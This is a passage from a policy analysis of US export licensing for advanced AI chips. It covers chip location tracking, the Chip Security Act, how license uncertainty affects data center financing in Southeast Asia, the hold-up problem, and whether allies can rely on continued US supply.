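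A fast answer is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The method also can't identify who is using the chip, so a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia will pass every location check even if a Chinese company rents it there. Tracking can therefore help catch smugglers, but it can't replace the customer checks in section 744.24.

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to impose the verification requirement. It leaves the method open and allows software, hardware or periodic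 on-site inspections.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that operators can prepare for periodic inspections and move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman is not a lawyer and says the analysis is not deeply researched, but the objection is sound. The bill doesn't require inspections to be unannounced, so their value will depend on how the Commerce Department designs them.

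The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia had announced optional monitoring software in December 2025, and Reuters reported at the time that the software could estimate a chip's location from signal delays. The method seems feasible, at least when the chip's owner cooperates, but a smuggler has every reason to disconnect the chip or interfere with the software.

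The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills in the defense package, was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports that the three bills had changed only minimally. If Congress passes the package in December, the one-year limit in the committee's version would give the Commerce Department until December 2027 to act. That version covers chip exports and transfers, so it would probably not affect a chip already installed in Frankfurt unless the owner resold or moved it.

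### Switching chips off, or letting them wear out

Location verification shows where a chip is but doesn't stop it from working. Nvidia denies that it can disable its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that they have no "kill switches" or backdoors and should not have them, because attackers could exploit them too. Chinese regulators had summoned the company a few days earlier over possible backdoors in its H20 chip. No publicly known case contradicts Nvidia's denial, but buyers can't fully verify it because they can't inspect everything in the chip and its built-in software.

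Washington could still do gradual damage without a kill switch. If BIS put the Frankfurt operator on the Entity List, the operator's 5,000 H100s would keep running with the software already installed. The operator could also keep using openly published software such as PyTorch, a common tool for building AI models, because such software generally falls outside the EAR. But Nvidia and the server maker would need a license to supply controlled updates, replacement chips or US-made parts.

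Operators would probably feel the shortage of parts first. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 5,000 chips would have about 450 such faults a year, equal to 9% of the number of chips. The operator would lose less capacity than that, because some of the chips would work again after a restart or a repair. It could also repair one server with parts from another, but each such repair would leave fewer working machines. The faults would disrupt large training runs most, because one failed chip can stop thousands of others.

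Outdated software would cause problems more slowly. Security flaws would go unpatched, and new models might need versions of Nvidia's software that the operator could not get. A data center that runs the same few models could probably continue for years, while one that competes to train new models would soon fall behind.

A customer that rents computing power from a US cloud company has much less time. The provider can close the customer's account the same day, and the customer has no chips of its own to use instead.

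## How license uncertainty changes investment decisions

A data center developer usually commits to land, electricity and a building before BIS decides whether it can have the chips. The credit rating agency Fitch Ratings describes this sequence in a report, summarized in Chinese by 聯合新聞網 in *惠譽信評：美國晶片管制將重塑亞洲資料中心融資格局*. Developers tend to buy chips and sign their final customers late in a project. A license application must name both the chips and the end user, so by the time a developer can apply, it has already spent much of the money.

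Some of these commitments are hard to get out of. Malaysia's investment minister, Johari Ghani, told Parliament in October 2026 that data centers would have to pay for the electricity they had contracted for even if they didn't use it, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

The developer also needs more than one approval. A building lasts for decades, but Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, and large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years. An operator that can't get new licenses could keep running its old chips, but it would gradually lose customers to competitors with faster ones.

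### Hold-up

Economists call this the hold-up problem. A buyer's bargaining position gets worse once it has spent money that is useless without the seller's next delivery. Suppose a Thai company plans a site that costs $300 million and would be worth $500 million to it once the chips are installed and paid for. Before building, the company would turn down a license whose conditions cost it more than $200 million, because the project would lose money. After building, it can't recover the $300 million, so it is better off accepting any conditions that cost less than $500 million. The conditions might include giving up a Chinese customer or investing in the United States.

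License uncertainty can reduce investment even if US officials never exploit it, because a company that anticipates the risk may build a smaller site or none at all.

Two companies can protect themselves against hold-up by signing a long-term contract or merging. A Thai buyer can sign a long-term contract with Nvidia, but BIS doesn't promise future licenses. The validated end user status for data centers came closest to such a promise, and BIS abolished it in November 2026. The nearest equivalent to a merger is for the buyer to become a subsidiary of a US company.

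Licensing also differs from the textbook case because the seller doesn't control the approval. Nvidia loses a sale whenever BIS refuses a license, so it has a reason to share the buyer's risk. It has offered some customers financial guarantees, support for the chips' residual value and commitments to rent computing power, according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny of Asia AI*, a Reuters report in The Business Times from early December.

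### Building now or waiting for the license

A developer can reduce the risk by waiting for a decision before it builds, but then it opens later. The following calculation is illustrative, and its figures are invented:

- *S* is the sunk cost, $300 million, which the developer loses if BIS refuses the license.
- *V* is the value of the project if the chips arrive on time, $500 million.
- *D* is the cost of each month's delay, $10 million.
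- *m* is the number of months until BIS decides, here six.
- *p* is the probability of approval.

A developer that builds now pays *S* whatever happens and receives *V* only if BIS approves. One that waits pays *S* only after approval, but the project is then worth less because it opens *m* months late. The expected profits are:

Build now: p × V − S

Wait: p × (V − m × D − S)

Building now is the better choice when the expected cost of delay, p × m × D, exceeds the expected loss on a site without chips, (1 − p) × S.

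| Chance of approval | Expected profit from building now | Expected profit from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $175 million | $133 million | Build now |
| 90% | $150 million | $126 million | Build now |
| 70% | $50 million | $98 million | Wait |
| 50% | −$50 million | $70 million | Wait |

The two choices are equally good at a probability of about 83%. If BIS took a year to decide, that figure would fall to 71%, because waiting would cost more. Slow licensing can therefore push developers into building without a license, even though it doesn't improve their chances of getting one. The figure also falls to 71% if BIS still takes six months but the developer could recover half of *S*, for example by selling the site to a company that needs no license.

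In practice, developers don't know *p*. A Malaysian buyer has no past approval rate to go by, because the requirement is new. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story, quotes a cloud provider executive complaining of a "new rule but no guidance on execution". Waiting a few months is more attractive when a developer expects to learn more about its chances of approval in that time.

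### Five orders in a row

In the second illustrative calculation, an operator places one order a year for five years, and each order has a 95% chance of approval. If the decisions are independent, the chance that BIS approves all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

The decisions aren't independent, because one rule change can affect every order at once. The table compares independent decisions with two simple kinds of dependence. In the last row, the operator faces a 5% annual risk of a rule change that also stops all its later orders.

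| Assumption | All five approved | None approved | Average number approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 77% | About 1 in 3 million | 4.75 |
| One decision for all five orders | 95% | 5% | 4.75 |
| A yearly 5% risk of a lasting ban | 77% | 5% | 4.3 |

When license decisions depend on one another, an operator is far more likely to lose all its orders, though not necessarily less likely to receive them all. An operator that loses one order in five has to manage with older chips for a while, but one that loses every order may not be able to repay its loans.

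A bank has the same problem with its whole portfolio. It normally limits its risk by lending to several companies, but that gives little protection if they all need approval under the same rule. In late November, Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, three people told the Financial Times. Buyers in all four countries lost their deliveries together, within days of the rule taking effect, regardless of the merits of their orders. The halt may be short. Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático* cites a Wall Street Journal report that shipments should resume once Nvidia has tightened its checks on partners in the region.

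### What lenders did

Lenders knew about the risk before November. Loans to data center companies in Asia-Pacific have totaled about $49 billion since 2023, according to *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. The loans are often secured on customer contracts and sometimes on the chips. In the months before the rule, lenders financing chips for Chinese customers began seeking large termination fees, higher upfront payments and early repayment. One proposed loan would have required GMI Cloud, an Nvidia partner, to repay everything early if the United States put its customer Tencent on a restricted list.

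Some Malaysian data center deals were already on hold, according to Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," he said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He didn't name the deals, so outsiders can't check whether licensing was the main reason.

After the announcement, many more lenders hesitated. The table combines the Reuters report with a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*. Most of the borrowers are neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. Nearly all the information comes from anonymous sources.

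| Borrower | Loan | Purpose | Reported position in late November or early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | Nvidia chips and cloud infrastructure in Indonesia | Signed in September, but the company hasn't drawn any money and the sale of shares in the loan to other lenders has stalled |
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Data centers in Malaysia, with ByteDance among the customers | Some lenders have delayed to investigate further |
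| Aolani | $480 million | Computing power for ByteDance | Several banks are reconsidering |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | A Malaysian data center for Alibaba and others | One bank has declined, others are asking questions |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Chips for Tencent's use in Thailand | At least one fund has declined |
| PaleBlueDot | About $600 million | A South Korean site for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu | Lenders are asking whether it needs a license |

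For most of these borrowers, the new country list is only part of the problem. They planned to serve large Chinese customers, and the data center control can require a license for that anywhere outside the United States. PaleBlueDot is a Californian company building in South Korea, so neither its nationality nor its location would normally be a problem. The best evidence of the country list's effect is Zankore, a joint project of the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Nokia and Nvidia. Its lenders are asking whether the chips can lawfully be shipped to and used in Indonesia, and what happens if BIS delays, denies or withdraws a license. But they are also asking about remote access, so Zankore doesn't fully isolate the effect of the country list.

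Lawyers expect stricter loan terms. Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters that lenders may want to see a US license before they release money for chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises lenders to add export controls to the events that put a borrower in default. Citigroup and JPMorgan have already added export-control terms to the loan for Bridge, as Dina (2026) reports in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*. Such terms protect the bank better than the operator, which, Purush points out, could lose a major customer and still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest.

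Operators with Chinese customers could look for other customers. Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* quotes Greg Poling of CSIS, who summarized Washington's message to buyers of top US chips as "you can't have Chinese customers, period". The rule is less strict than that, since it allows rentals below the threshold and case-by-case licenses above it, but a cautious lender may well draw the same conclusion.

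Replacing those customers would be expensive. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of working data center capacity in the four Southeast Asian countries is linked to China, or up to 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Her employer, the bank Natixis, is one of Zankore's lenders. In The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026), Natixis cites a cost model in which a mostly debt-funded cluster of Nvidia B200 chips must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. On those figures, a cluster that stood empty for three months would need twelve months of full occupancy to recover the loss.

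### Delayed projects and cancelled projects

Delays are much better documented than cancellations. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his institution had put new deals on hold and that clarity might take three to six months. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance might drop its agreement with Aolani. The data center company DayOne paused its plans for a US listing. But no project is publicly known to have been cancelled or moved to another country because BIS refused it a license. This is weak evidence that refusals are harmless, since BIS had been taking applications under the new country list for only about two weeks when most of the reporting ended.

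A former manager of a Malaysian project gave The Straits Times the most pessimistic forecast, that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen". He also said operators reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, even though they risked a penalty for not using it. Some of the signed capacity may therefore never have been firmly planned. Lee Ting Han, the official responsible for investment in Johor, where most of Malaysia's data centers are located, expected some delays but no widespread cancellations.

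A data center can also open late for reasons other than licensing. If Nvidia can't make enough chips, buyers wait even in Germany, where location alone doesn't trigger a license requirement. If the grid connection isn't ready, chips that have arrived can't run. A license delay is easiest to identify when the site has power and the seller has the chips but can't lawfully ship them. The causes are hard to separate in Abu Dhabi, where the first chips arrived almost six months after they were licensed.

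Electricity supply is a constraint in Malaysia. Johari Ghani put the maximum demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23.5 gigawatts. The investment bank Kenanga counts 12.3 gigawatts of planned capacity with a secured electricity supply, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). If the two figures cover the same projects, nearly half the demand would lack a secured supply even if BIS approved every license. Singapore's government rations new capacity, and in August it provisionally gave four operators 50 megawatts each.

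Financing was also getting harder to obtain. Bloomberg reported that a fall in AI shares had made some lenders nervous before the rule came out. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that Malaysia's data center industry already faced questions about financing and returns. Weak markets may have mattered as much as export controls when DayOne postponed its listing and the data center company AirTrunk postponed raising $1.5 billion through a Singapore property trust.

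US-owned projects in Malaysia offer a useful comparison with local ones over the next year. Both need the same electricity and scarce chips, but suppliers to the US-owned projects don't need a license just because the chips are going to Malaysia. If local projects without Chinese customers fall behind while US-owned ones stay on schedule, licensing is the most likely cause.

### The advantage of US cloud providers

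The exemption for US-owned recipients makes a site worth more to a US company than to a local one. In the first calculation, a US company that is sure of getting its chips makes a $200 million profit by building immediately. A Thai company with a 70% chance of approval has an expected profit of $98 million if it waits, and less if it builds now. The US company could pay up to $102 million more for the land and grid connection and still do as well as its rival.

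Landlords and banks already seem to prefer tenants and borrowers unaffected by license uncertainty. Digital Realty, one of the four operators with new capacity in Singapore, says it may favor customers who can import AI chips more easily, according to The Business Times' *'Chilling effect'*. Keppel, another of the four, expects little effect because most of its Singapore data centers are committed to US cloud companies. The Singaporean bank OCBC gave a similar reason for not worrying about its loans, according to NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips*.

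Building owners are also safer than neoclouds because they can change tenants, while a neocloud that has borrowed to buy chips has fewer options. Fitch expects the owners to handle the initial shock fairly well, since tenants still owe rent under the rule. Natixis estimates that 84% of Southeast Asian capacity is in buildings where tenants install their own equipment. If a Chinese tenant leaves such a building in Johor, Microsoft or Google can move in without a license.

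A country that rents from US cloud companies still gets computing power, so its hospitals and banks can keep using AI. It also keeps the construction work, rent and electricity sales. But the profit from renting out the chips goes to the US owner, which also decides which customers come first when capacity is short. Hendrichs says the rule hurts anyone who wants to own chips, "like telcos, research institutes and sovereign AI projects". A Thai university that needs a few hundred chips for a year may still be better off renting, because it avoids the sunk cost. A government that wants to keep a national AI service running during a dispute with Washington has a stronger reason to own its chips.

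### The threat to tax overseas data centers

The rule favored American companies that build data centers abroad. On 20 November, the day after it took effect, President Trump threatened those companies with "a tremendous tax", saying that otherwise "China will take all of them", as quoted in AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said his administration would not allow a proposed data center in Finland.

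The tax may never take effect. Trump admitted that he hadn't yet told his officials about it, and he gave no rate or date. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that Congress holds the power to tax and that Trump didn't say which presidential power he might use instead. Companies also have practical reasons to build abroad, such as foreign laws on where data must be stored and the need for fast connections to local users (Business Today, *‘Tremendous tax’*). Building at home is getting harder too. US voters favored limits on data centers in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia cited in IBTimes UK.

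For Malaysia or Thailand, such a tax would be worse than the license rule alone. Local companies would still need licenses, and the US companies that don't need them would have a reason to stay away. In the illustrative calculation, a tax of more than $102 million would cancel the US company's advantage over the Thai one without improving the Thai company's chances. Just before the threat, Kenanga's analysts had thought US cloud companies that met resistance at home might move more of their construction to Malaysia.

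The Gulf has mostly treated the threat as an opening for its own companies. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that unpredictable US policy was a risk but also "a tremendous opportunity". Gulf companies still plan to use US chips, however. Aleria, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, says it remains committed to Nvidia and is going ahead with installing 3,000 of its chips in Switzerland.

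### Investment that continued

Investment grew quickly in the years when BIS kept changing the rules. Borrowers in Asia-Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centers between January and 2 December 2026, according to Dealogic figures cited by Reuters. That was 45% more than in 2025. Malaysia approved 86 data center and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion, about $30 billion, in the first nine months of the year. Malaysian builders won a record RM18.2 billion of data center contracts.

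Almost all of this came before the November rule, so the figures can't show how investors responded to it. But earlier uncertainty, including the draft worldwide license rule in March, didn't stop the boom. Investors may have thought refusal unlikely, or expected profits large enough to cover the risk. Many also relied on demand that the controls had created, from Chinese companies that rented chips because they couldn't buy them.

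Analysts who wrote after the announcement mostly expected slower growth. Macquarie's Foo Zhiwei predicted a "slowdown, not a halt". An analyst at RHB, a Malaysian bank, expected chip orders for data centers already under construction to stay largely intact for six to twelve months. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, said it was still working on data center loans. But S&P Global Ratings thought lenders and operators would probably stay more cautious even if BIS withdrew the rule the next day, because they had seen that a decision in Washington could hurt their customers.

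Governments are trying to reduce the uncertainty. Singapore is talking to US officials about "trusted access" for its companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, and Malaysia has asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements. Meanwhile, Digital Realty says it has so many applicants for its 50 megawatts in Singapore that it has to choose among them.

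## The argument that dependence on US chips is reassuring

US officials and several analysts think licensing should make everyone more comfortable with large exports of AI chips. They tell Washington that it can sell widely because it can detect and punish misuse, and they tell allies that a country that buys US chips has good reasons to expect further deliveries. One claim can be true without the other. For example, even perfect detection of smuggling would not oblige the United States to supply Japan.

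### Selling widely, with licenses as the safeguard

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, describes three camps in the US debate. Supporters of *control* think it is too dangerous to let powerful AI spread beyond a few close allies. Supporters of *diffusion* want US technology to become entrenched in foreign markets quickly. Supporters of *leverage*, in the middle, want to use AI exports to get something from other countries. Licensing can appeal to the first two camps because it lets most sales go ahead while officials block the dangerous ones.

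In announcing the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the United States was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". President Trump said on 16 November that selling chips below the most advanced level was "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had gone further at a summit in India in February. The Atlantic Council reports that he offered to integrate partner countries' leading AI companies into US packages, with new financing and a technology branch of the Peace Corps to help with public services.

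Outside government, the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) argues that the United States should become the world's default AI supplier before China can make a credible offer, starting with treaty allies and important swing states. Fedasiuk's *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (2026) also favors exporting computing power to everyone except China. In the Hindustan Times interview *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, he defended the November rule but said it was "all going to come down to enforcement".

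Enforcement has been slow. Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that restricted B300 chips turned up in a data center used by China Telecom. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba, eighteen months after US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed need about a month for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so a customer with that many chips could have completed about eighteen such runs in that time.

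Officials also disagree about how strictly to enforce export controls. Business Today reports that Trump ordered a crackdown on chip smuggling in November, for the third time in 2026, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly opposed it.

Late detection is still useful, because BIS can stop a company's next delivery and AI companies need new chips every year or two. But BIS can't take back a model that someone has already trained. Licensing therefore reduces the risk of wide sales but doesn't eliminate it, and when licensing fails, it also hurts allied buyers. BIS responded to diversion through Southeast Asia by requiring licenses for locally owned buyers in four countries there, including buyers that had done nothing wrong.

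### Why allies might feel secure

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the most developed case for allies in *Forging a Pax Silica*. Allies used to rely on the values they shared with the United States, but he argues that these no longer protect them from changes in US politics. He doubts that a Democratic administration would be much more generous, since it might have its own security objections to exporting AI to allies that offer little in return. He therefore recommends that allies specialize in things the United States needs, such as chipmaking machines or advanced manufacturing, and integrate them into the US supply chain, so that a cutoff would hurt the United States too, whoever was president.

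Leicht concedes that this assurance is more conditional than the one the old alliances gave, but he thinks it is more reliable as long as allies keep producing something the United States wants.

The wider case for allies has four parts:

- A buyer that US officials have vetted has a recognized claim to supply.
- US chip companies need foreign revenue.
- The United States depends on allied machines, memory and factories.
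- A supplier that cuts off its friends loses future customers.

If all four are true, a Japanese company planning five years ahead only has to assume that Washington will avoid harming itself, and doesn't have to count on its goodwill.

### Does vetting create a claim to supply?

The Emirates are the best example in favor of this argument. G42 accepted strict security conditions and received first a license and then an exemption from licensing. Without the vetting, it would probably have received no top chips. But the exemption is temporary, so even a favored buyer has no permanent claim to the chips.

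A license permits Nvidia to ship chips but doesn't oblige it to deliver them, and under the EAR, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke the license without notice. In May 2024 BIS revoked licenses that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to supply Huawei. Huawei is a blacklisted Chinese company and not a typical customer, but BIS can revoke a license for a Thai hospital group under the same provision.

Companies can't earn every advantage through good behavior, either. A Japanese bank with an excellent compliance record has to apply for a license in Malaysia, while a US-owned company doesn't. BIS has also abolished validated end-user status for data centers, the status that most directly rewarded companies for being vetted.

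### Does Nvidia's interest restrain the government?

Washington has a strategic as well as a commercial reason to care about foreign sales. According to *Pax Silica*, by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, access to world markets helps Nvidia pay for its next generation of chips and stay about 18 months ahead of China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States can't match China's scale alone and needs allied demand as well as allied production. However, the open markets *Pax Silica* describes are for earlier generations of chips, so its argument is less reassuring to a buyer who needs the newest ones.

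Nvidia's influence on policy has been uneven. The administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule after industry and US partners protested, and Nvidia helped keep the GAIN AI Act out of the 2025 defense package. But it lobbied against limits on remote access, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), and BIS imposed them anyway.

Investors may have more influence than lobbyists. The commentator Zvi writes in *AI #196* that the stock market fell so far that Trump intervened to have Huang reinstated. If that is right, a chip policy that badly hurt Nvidia's share price might not last long either. But investors care about Nvidia's total sales, and refusing one Polish university would hardly change that total.

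Nvidia may not lose much from a blocked order. If BIS stops a Korean company from buying $400 million worth of chips (10,000 at $40,000 each), Nvidia loses nothing as long as a company in Texas buys them at the same price. If the best other offer is 10% lower, Nvidia loses $40 million. When chips are scarce, another buyer is more likely to pay full price, so Nvidia has the least reason to fight for foreign buyers.

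Nvidia also has to protect itself from penalties. Tom's Hardware reports that the company told data center operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. After the new rule, Nvidia told server makers to stop shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. A buyer in Jakarta may find the seller more cautious than the law requires.

### What allies could hold back

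The United States can't substantially slow China's technological development without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment, as the MIT Center for International Studies points out. Nvidia needs the same allies to make its products. The table shows what each ally could withhold from the United States or its suppliers, with rough estimates of speed.

| Ally | What it could withhold | How quickly Nvidia would suffer | Harm to the ally |
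|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines and their servicing | Slowly, because factories already have machines | ASML loses its largest customers and may lose the US-made light sources in its best machines |
| Japan | Chipmaking materials and equipment | Once factories run out of stock | Japanese suppliers lose sales, and Japan relies on US military protection |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Once Nvidia's suppliers run out of stock | Samsung and SK Hynix lose some of their best business, and South Korea relies on US military protection |
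| Taiwan | Finished chips from TSMC's factories | Almost at once | Taiwan loses its most important export and risks its supply of US weapons |

No government is likely to shut down much of the world's chip industry in response to BIS delaying an order for 5,000 chips. If Taiwan stopped making Nvidia's chips, buyers in Germany and Japan wouldn't get theirs either.

The Netherlands has already seen the harm a smaller dispute can do. In 2025 its government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars and other products. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and European carmakers ran short. Lawfare concludes that unilateral attempts to deal with the problem mostly left Europe caught in the middle. That dispute was with China, but Washington could retaliate too.

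Allies have a cheaper option: refusing to copy US controls on China. This can even benefit their companies in the short run. ASML earned nearly a third of its 2025 revenue in China, according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Washington had to negotiate for Dutch cooperation. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay skeptical of how much power chokepoints give, dates the talks over ASML's machines to 2022–2024. When BIS extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had introduced their own controls.

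That exemption is good evidence that US dependence on allies can restrain Washington. But BIS did not extend it to South Korea or Taiwan, although Nvidia needs Korean memory and Taiwanese factories at least as urgently as it needs new Dutch machines. BIS evidently gave more weight to a country's cooperation on China than to whether it supplied an indispensable product.

Congress may pass the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match US limits on selling and repairing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply the US limits to their machines. Freedom Bunker says the bill was due to be added to the annual defense package. The Dutch prime minister and trade minister both lobbied against it, and a foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico such measures were "unacceptable between partners". If Congress passes the bill unchanged,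 ASML's near-indispensable position will not have protected the Netherlands' most valuable technology exports from US control.

Leicht himself thinks the allies' leverage may be temporary, because the United States is trying to build up at home the same industries it seeks in its allies. Allies may also hesitate to expand production or share technology if they expect US companies to replace them. The Brussels think tank CERRE already warns in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) that relations could drift into "managed interdependence", in which the EU and the United States need each other but one side has more leverage.

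### Would a cutoff drive customers away?

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three risks for countries that import AI: higher prices, reduced supply and a complete cutoff. He writes mainly about AI services, but chip buyers face similar risks. He thinks a complete cutoff would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time, so governments would use it only in an extreme case.

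In June 2026 the US administration briefly cut off foreign users' access to AI models, though not to chips. On 12 June it ordered the US company Anthropic to suspend non-Americans' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, days after their release. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes an immediate backlash from European politicians and companies. Within a week, more than 100 senior US and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

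The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Why Pax Silica Is About More Than AI Chips* attributes this to new safeguards on the models. Fable 5 returned the next day, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of approved organizations. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg later said the restrictions were meant to keep infrastructure safe. Fear of losing customers may have shortened the cutoff but didn't prevent it.

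The customers didn't leave quickly, either. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while the order was still in force. In November the Commission's Henna Virkkunen still described the United States as traditionally the EU's closest partner on security and technology. She also acknowledged that Europe depends heavily on AI chips from a few US companies, according to UA.News' *Virkkunen urges cooperation on AI chips only with highly trusted partners*.

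A bad reputation has slower effects. The Atlantic Council says that excessive use of unilateral measures increases Europe's desire to rely less on US supply chains. But new suppliers take years to build, so a president who wants a concession this year may leave the consequences to a successor.

Reputation also gives less protection against reduced supply than against a complete cutoff. Leicht compares the risk to the one posed by oil exporters, which can always claim that a practical constraint is limiting deliveries. A slow license decision is similarly ambiguous. If a Malaysian company waits nine months for a license, outsiders can't easily tell whether BIS is short of staff, investigating the buyer or pressuring Malaysia's government.

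### Close allies' orders so far

Close allies have received large orders of US chips. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100-class AI processor with a general-purpose one. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened two months earlier, has 5,448 of them. When the two systems opened, US export regulations contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS had chosen not to enforce.

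These deliveries are reassuring, but they don't show how BIS would judge an application from a German or British buyer at home. Those buyers' location didn't trigger a license requirement, so BIS had no such applications to refuse. Allied companies do need licenses for some projects elsewhere, such as a German company's data center in Malaysia, but the law keeps those decisions confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate for allies.

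Even close allies have had some warnings:

- In December 2025 the United States stopped carrying out its Tech Prosperity Deal with Britain, reportedly to win concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy issues. Leicht had praised the deal as a model, and in February 2026 he wrote that it was still stalled. The suspension did not create a license requirement for British chip buyers.
- Norway, a member of NATO, was on an early list of countries for the November rule, according to a report by The Information that The Tech Portal cites. It is not on the final list.
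- Thailand, a US treaty ally since 1954, is on the final list. Thai buyers then lost deliveries when Nvidia halted its server shipments.

Nvidia's halt was its response to a new rule, not the result of a refused license application, but the immediate result is the same for a Thai buyer with an empty data center. Thailand is also a less close US ally than Japan, so its treatment is only a rough guide to what Japan could expect.

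### How hard each promise is to undo

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says changes to it disrupt planning in allied countries. A US promise is therefore worth more to a buyer if a future official can't easily reverse it. The table compares the main kinds of promise.

| Form of promise | Who can undo it | What that takes | Does it exist for AI chips? |
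|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | The speaker or a successor | Another speech | Yes |
| Declaration | Any signatory | No legal step, because it isn't binding | Yes, Pax Silica |
| Multi-year license | BIS | Revocation, possibly without notice | Yes, for particular orders |
| Exemption in a BIS rule | BIS | A new rule, which can take effect at once | Yes, for example for US-owned buyers in Malaysia |
| Exemption required by statute | Congress | A new law, unless the conditions for the exemption lapse | No |
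| Treaty | In practice, the president | Withdrawal, usually after a notice period | None that guarantees supply |

Public statements can lead buyers to expect more or less access to chips than they will get. In November 2025, Trump told CBS that the United States would not let anyone else have the most advanced chips. Less than three weeks later, the Commerce Department approved the sale of top Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

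The Pax Silica declaration commits the United States only to try to provide access. Yet a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reviewed, tells partners that signing is "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The letter would exclude countries that also join China's rival organization, according to The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. Reuters couldn't establish whether or when Washington would send it. If it does, partners will have to give up the Chinese option without a guarantee of US supply. CEPA, another Washington think tank, says the coalition's commitments are vague and that "America First" politics offers allies little reassurance.

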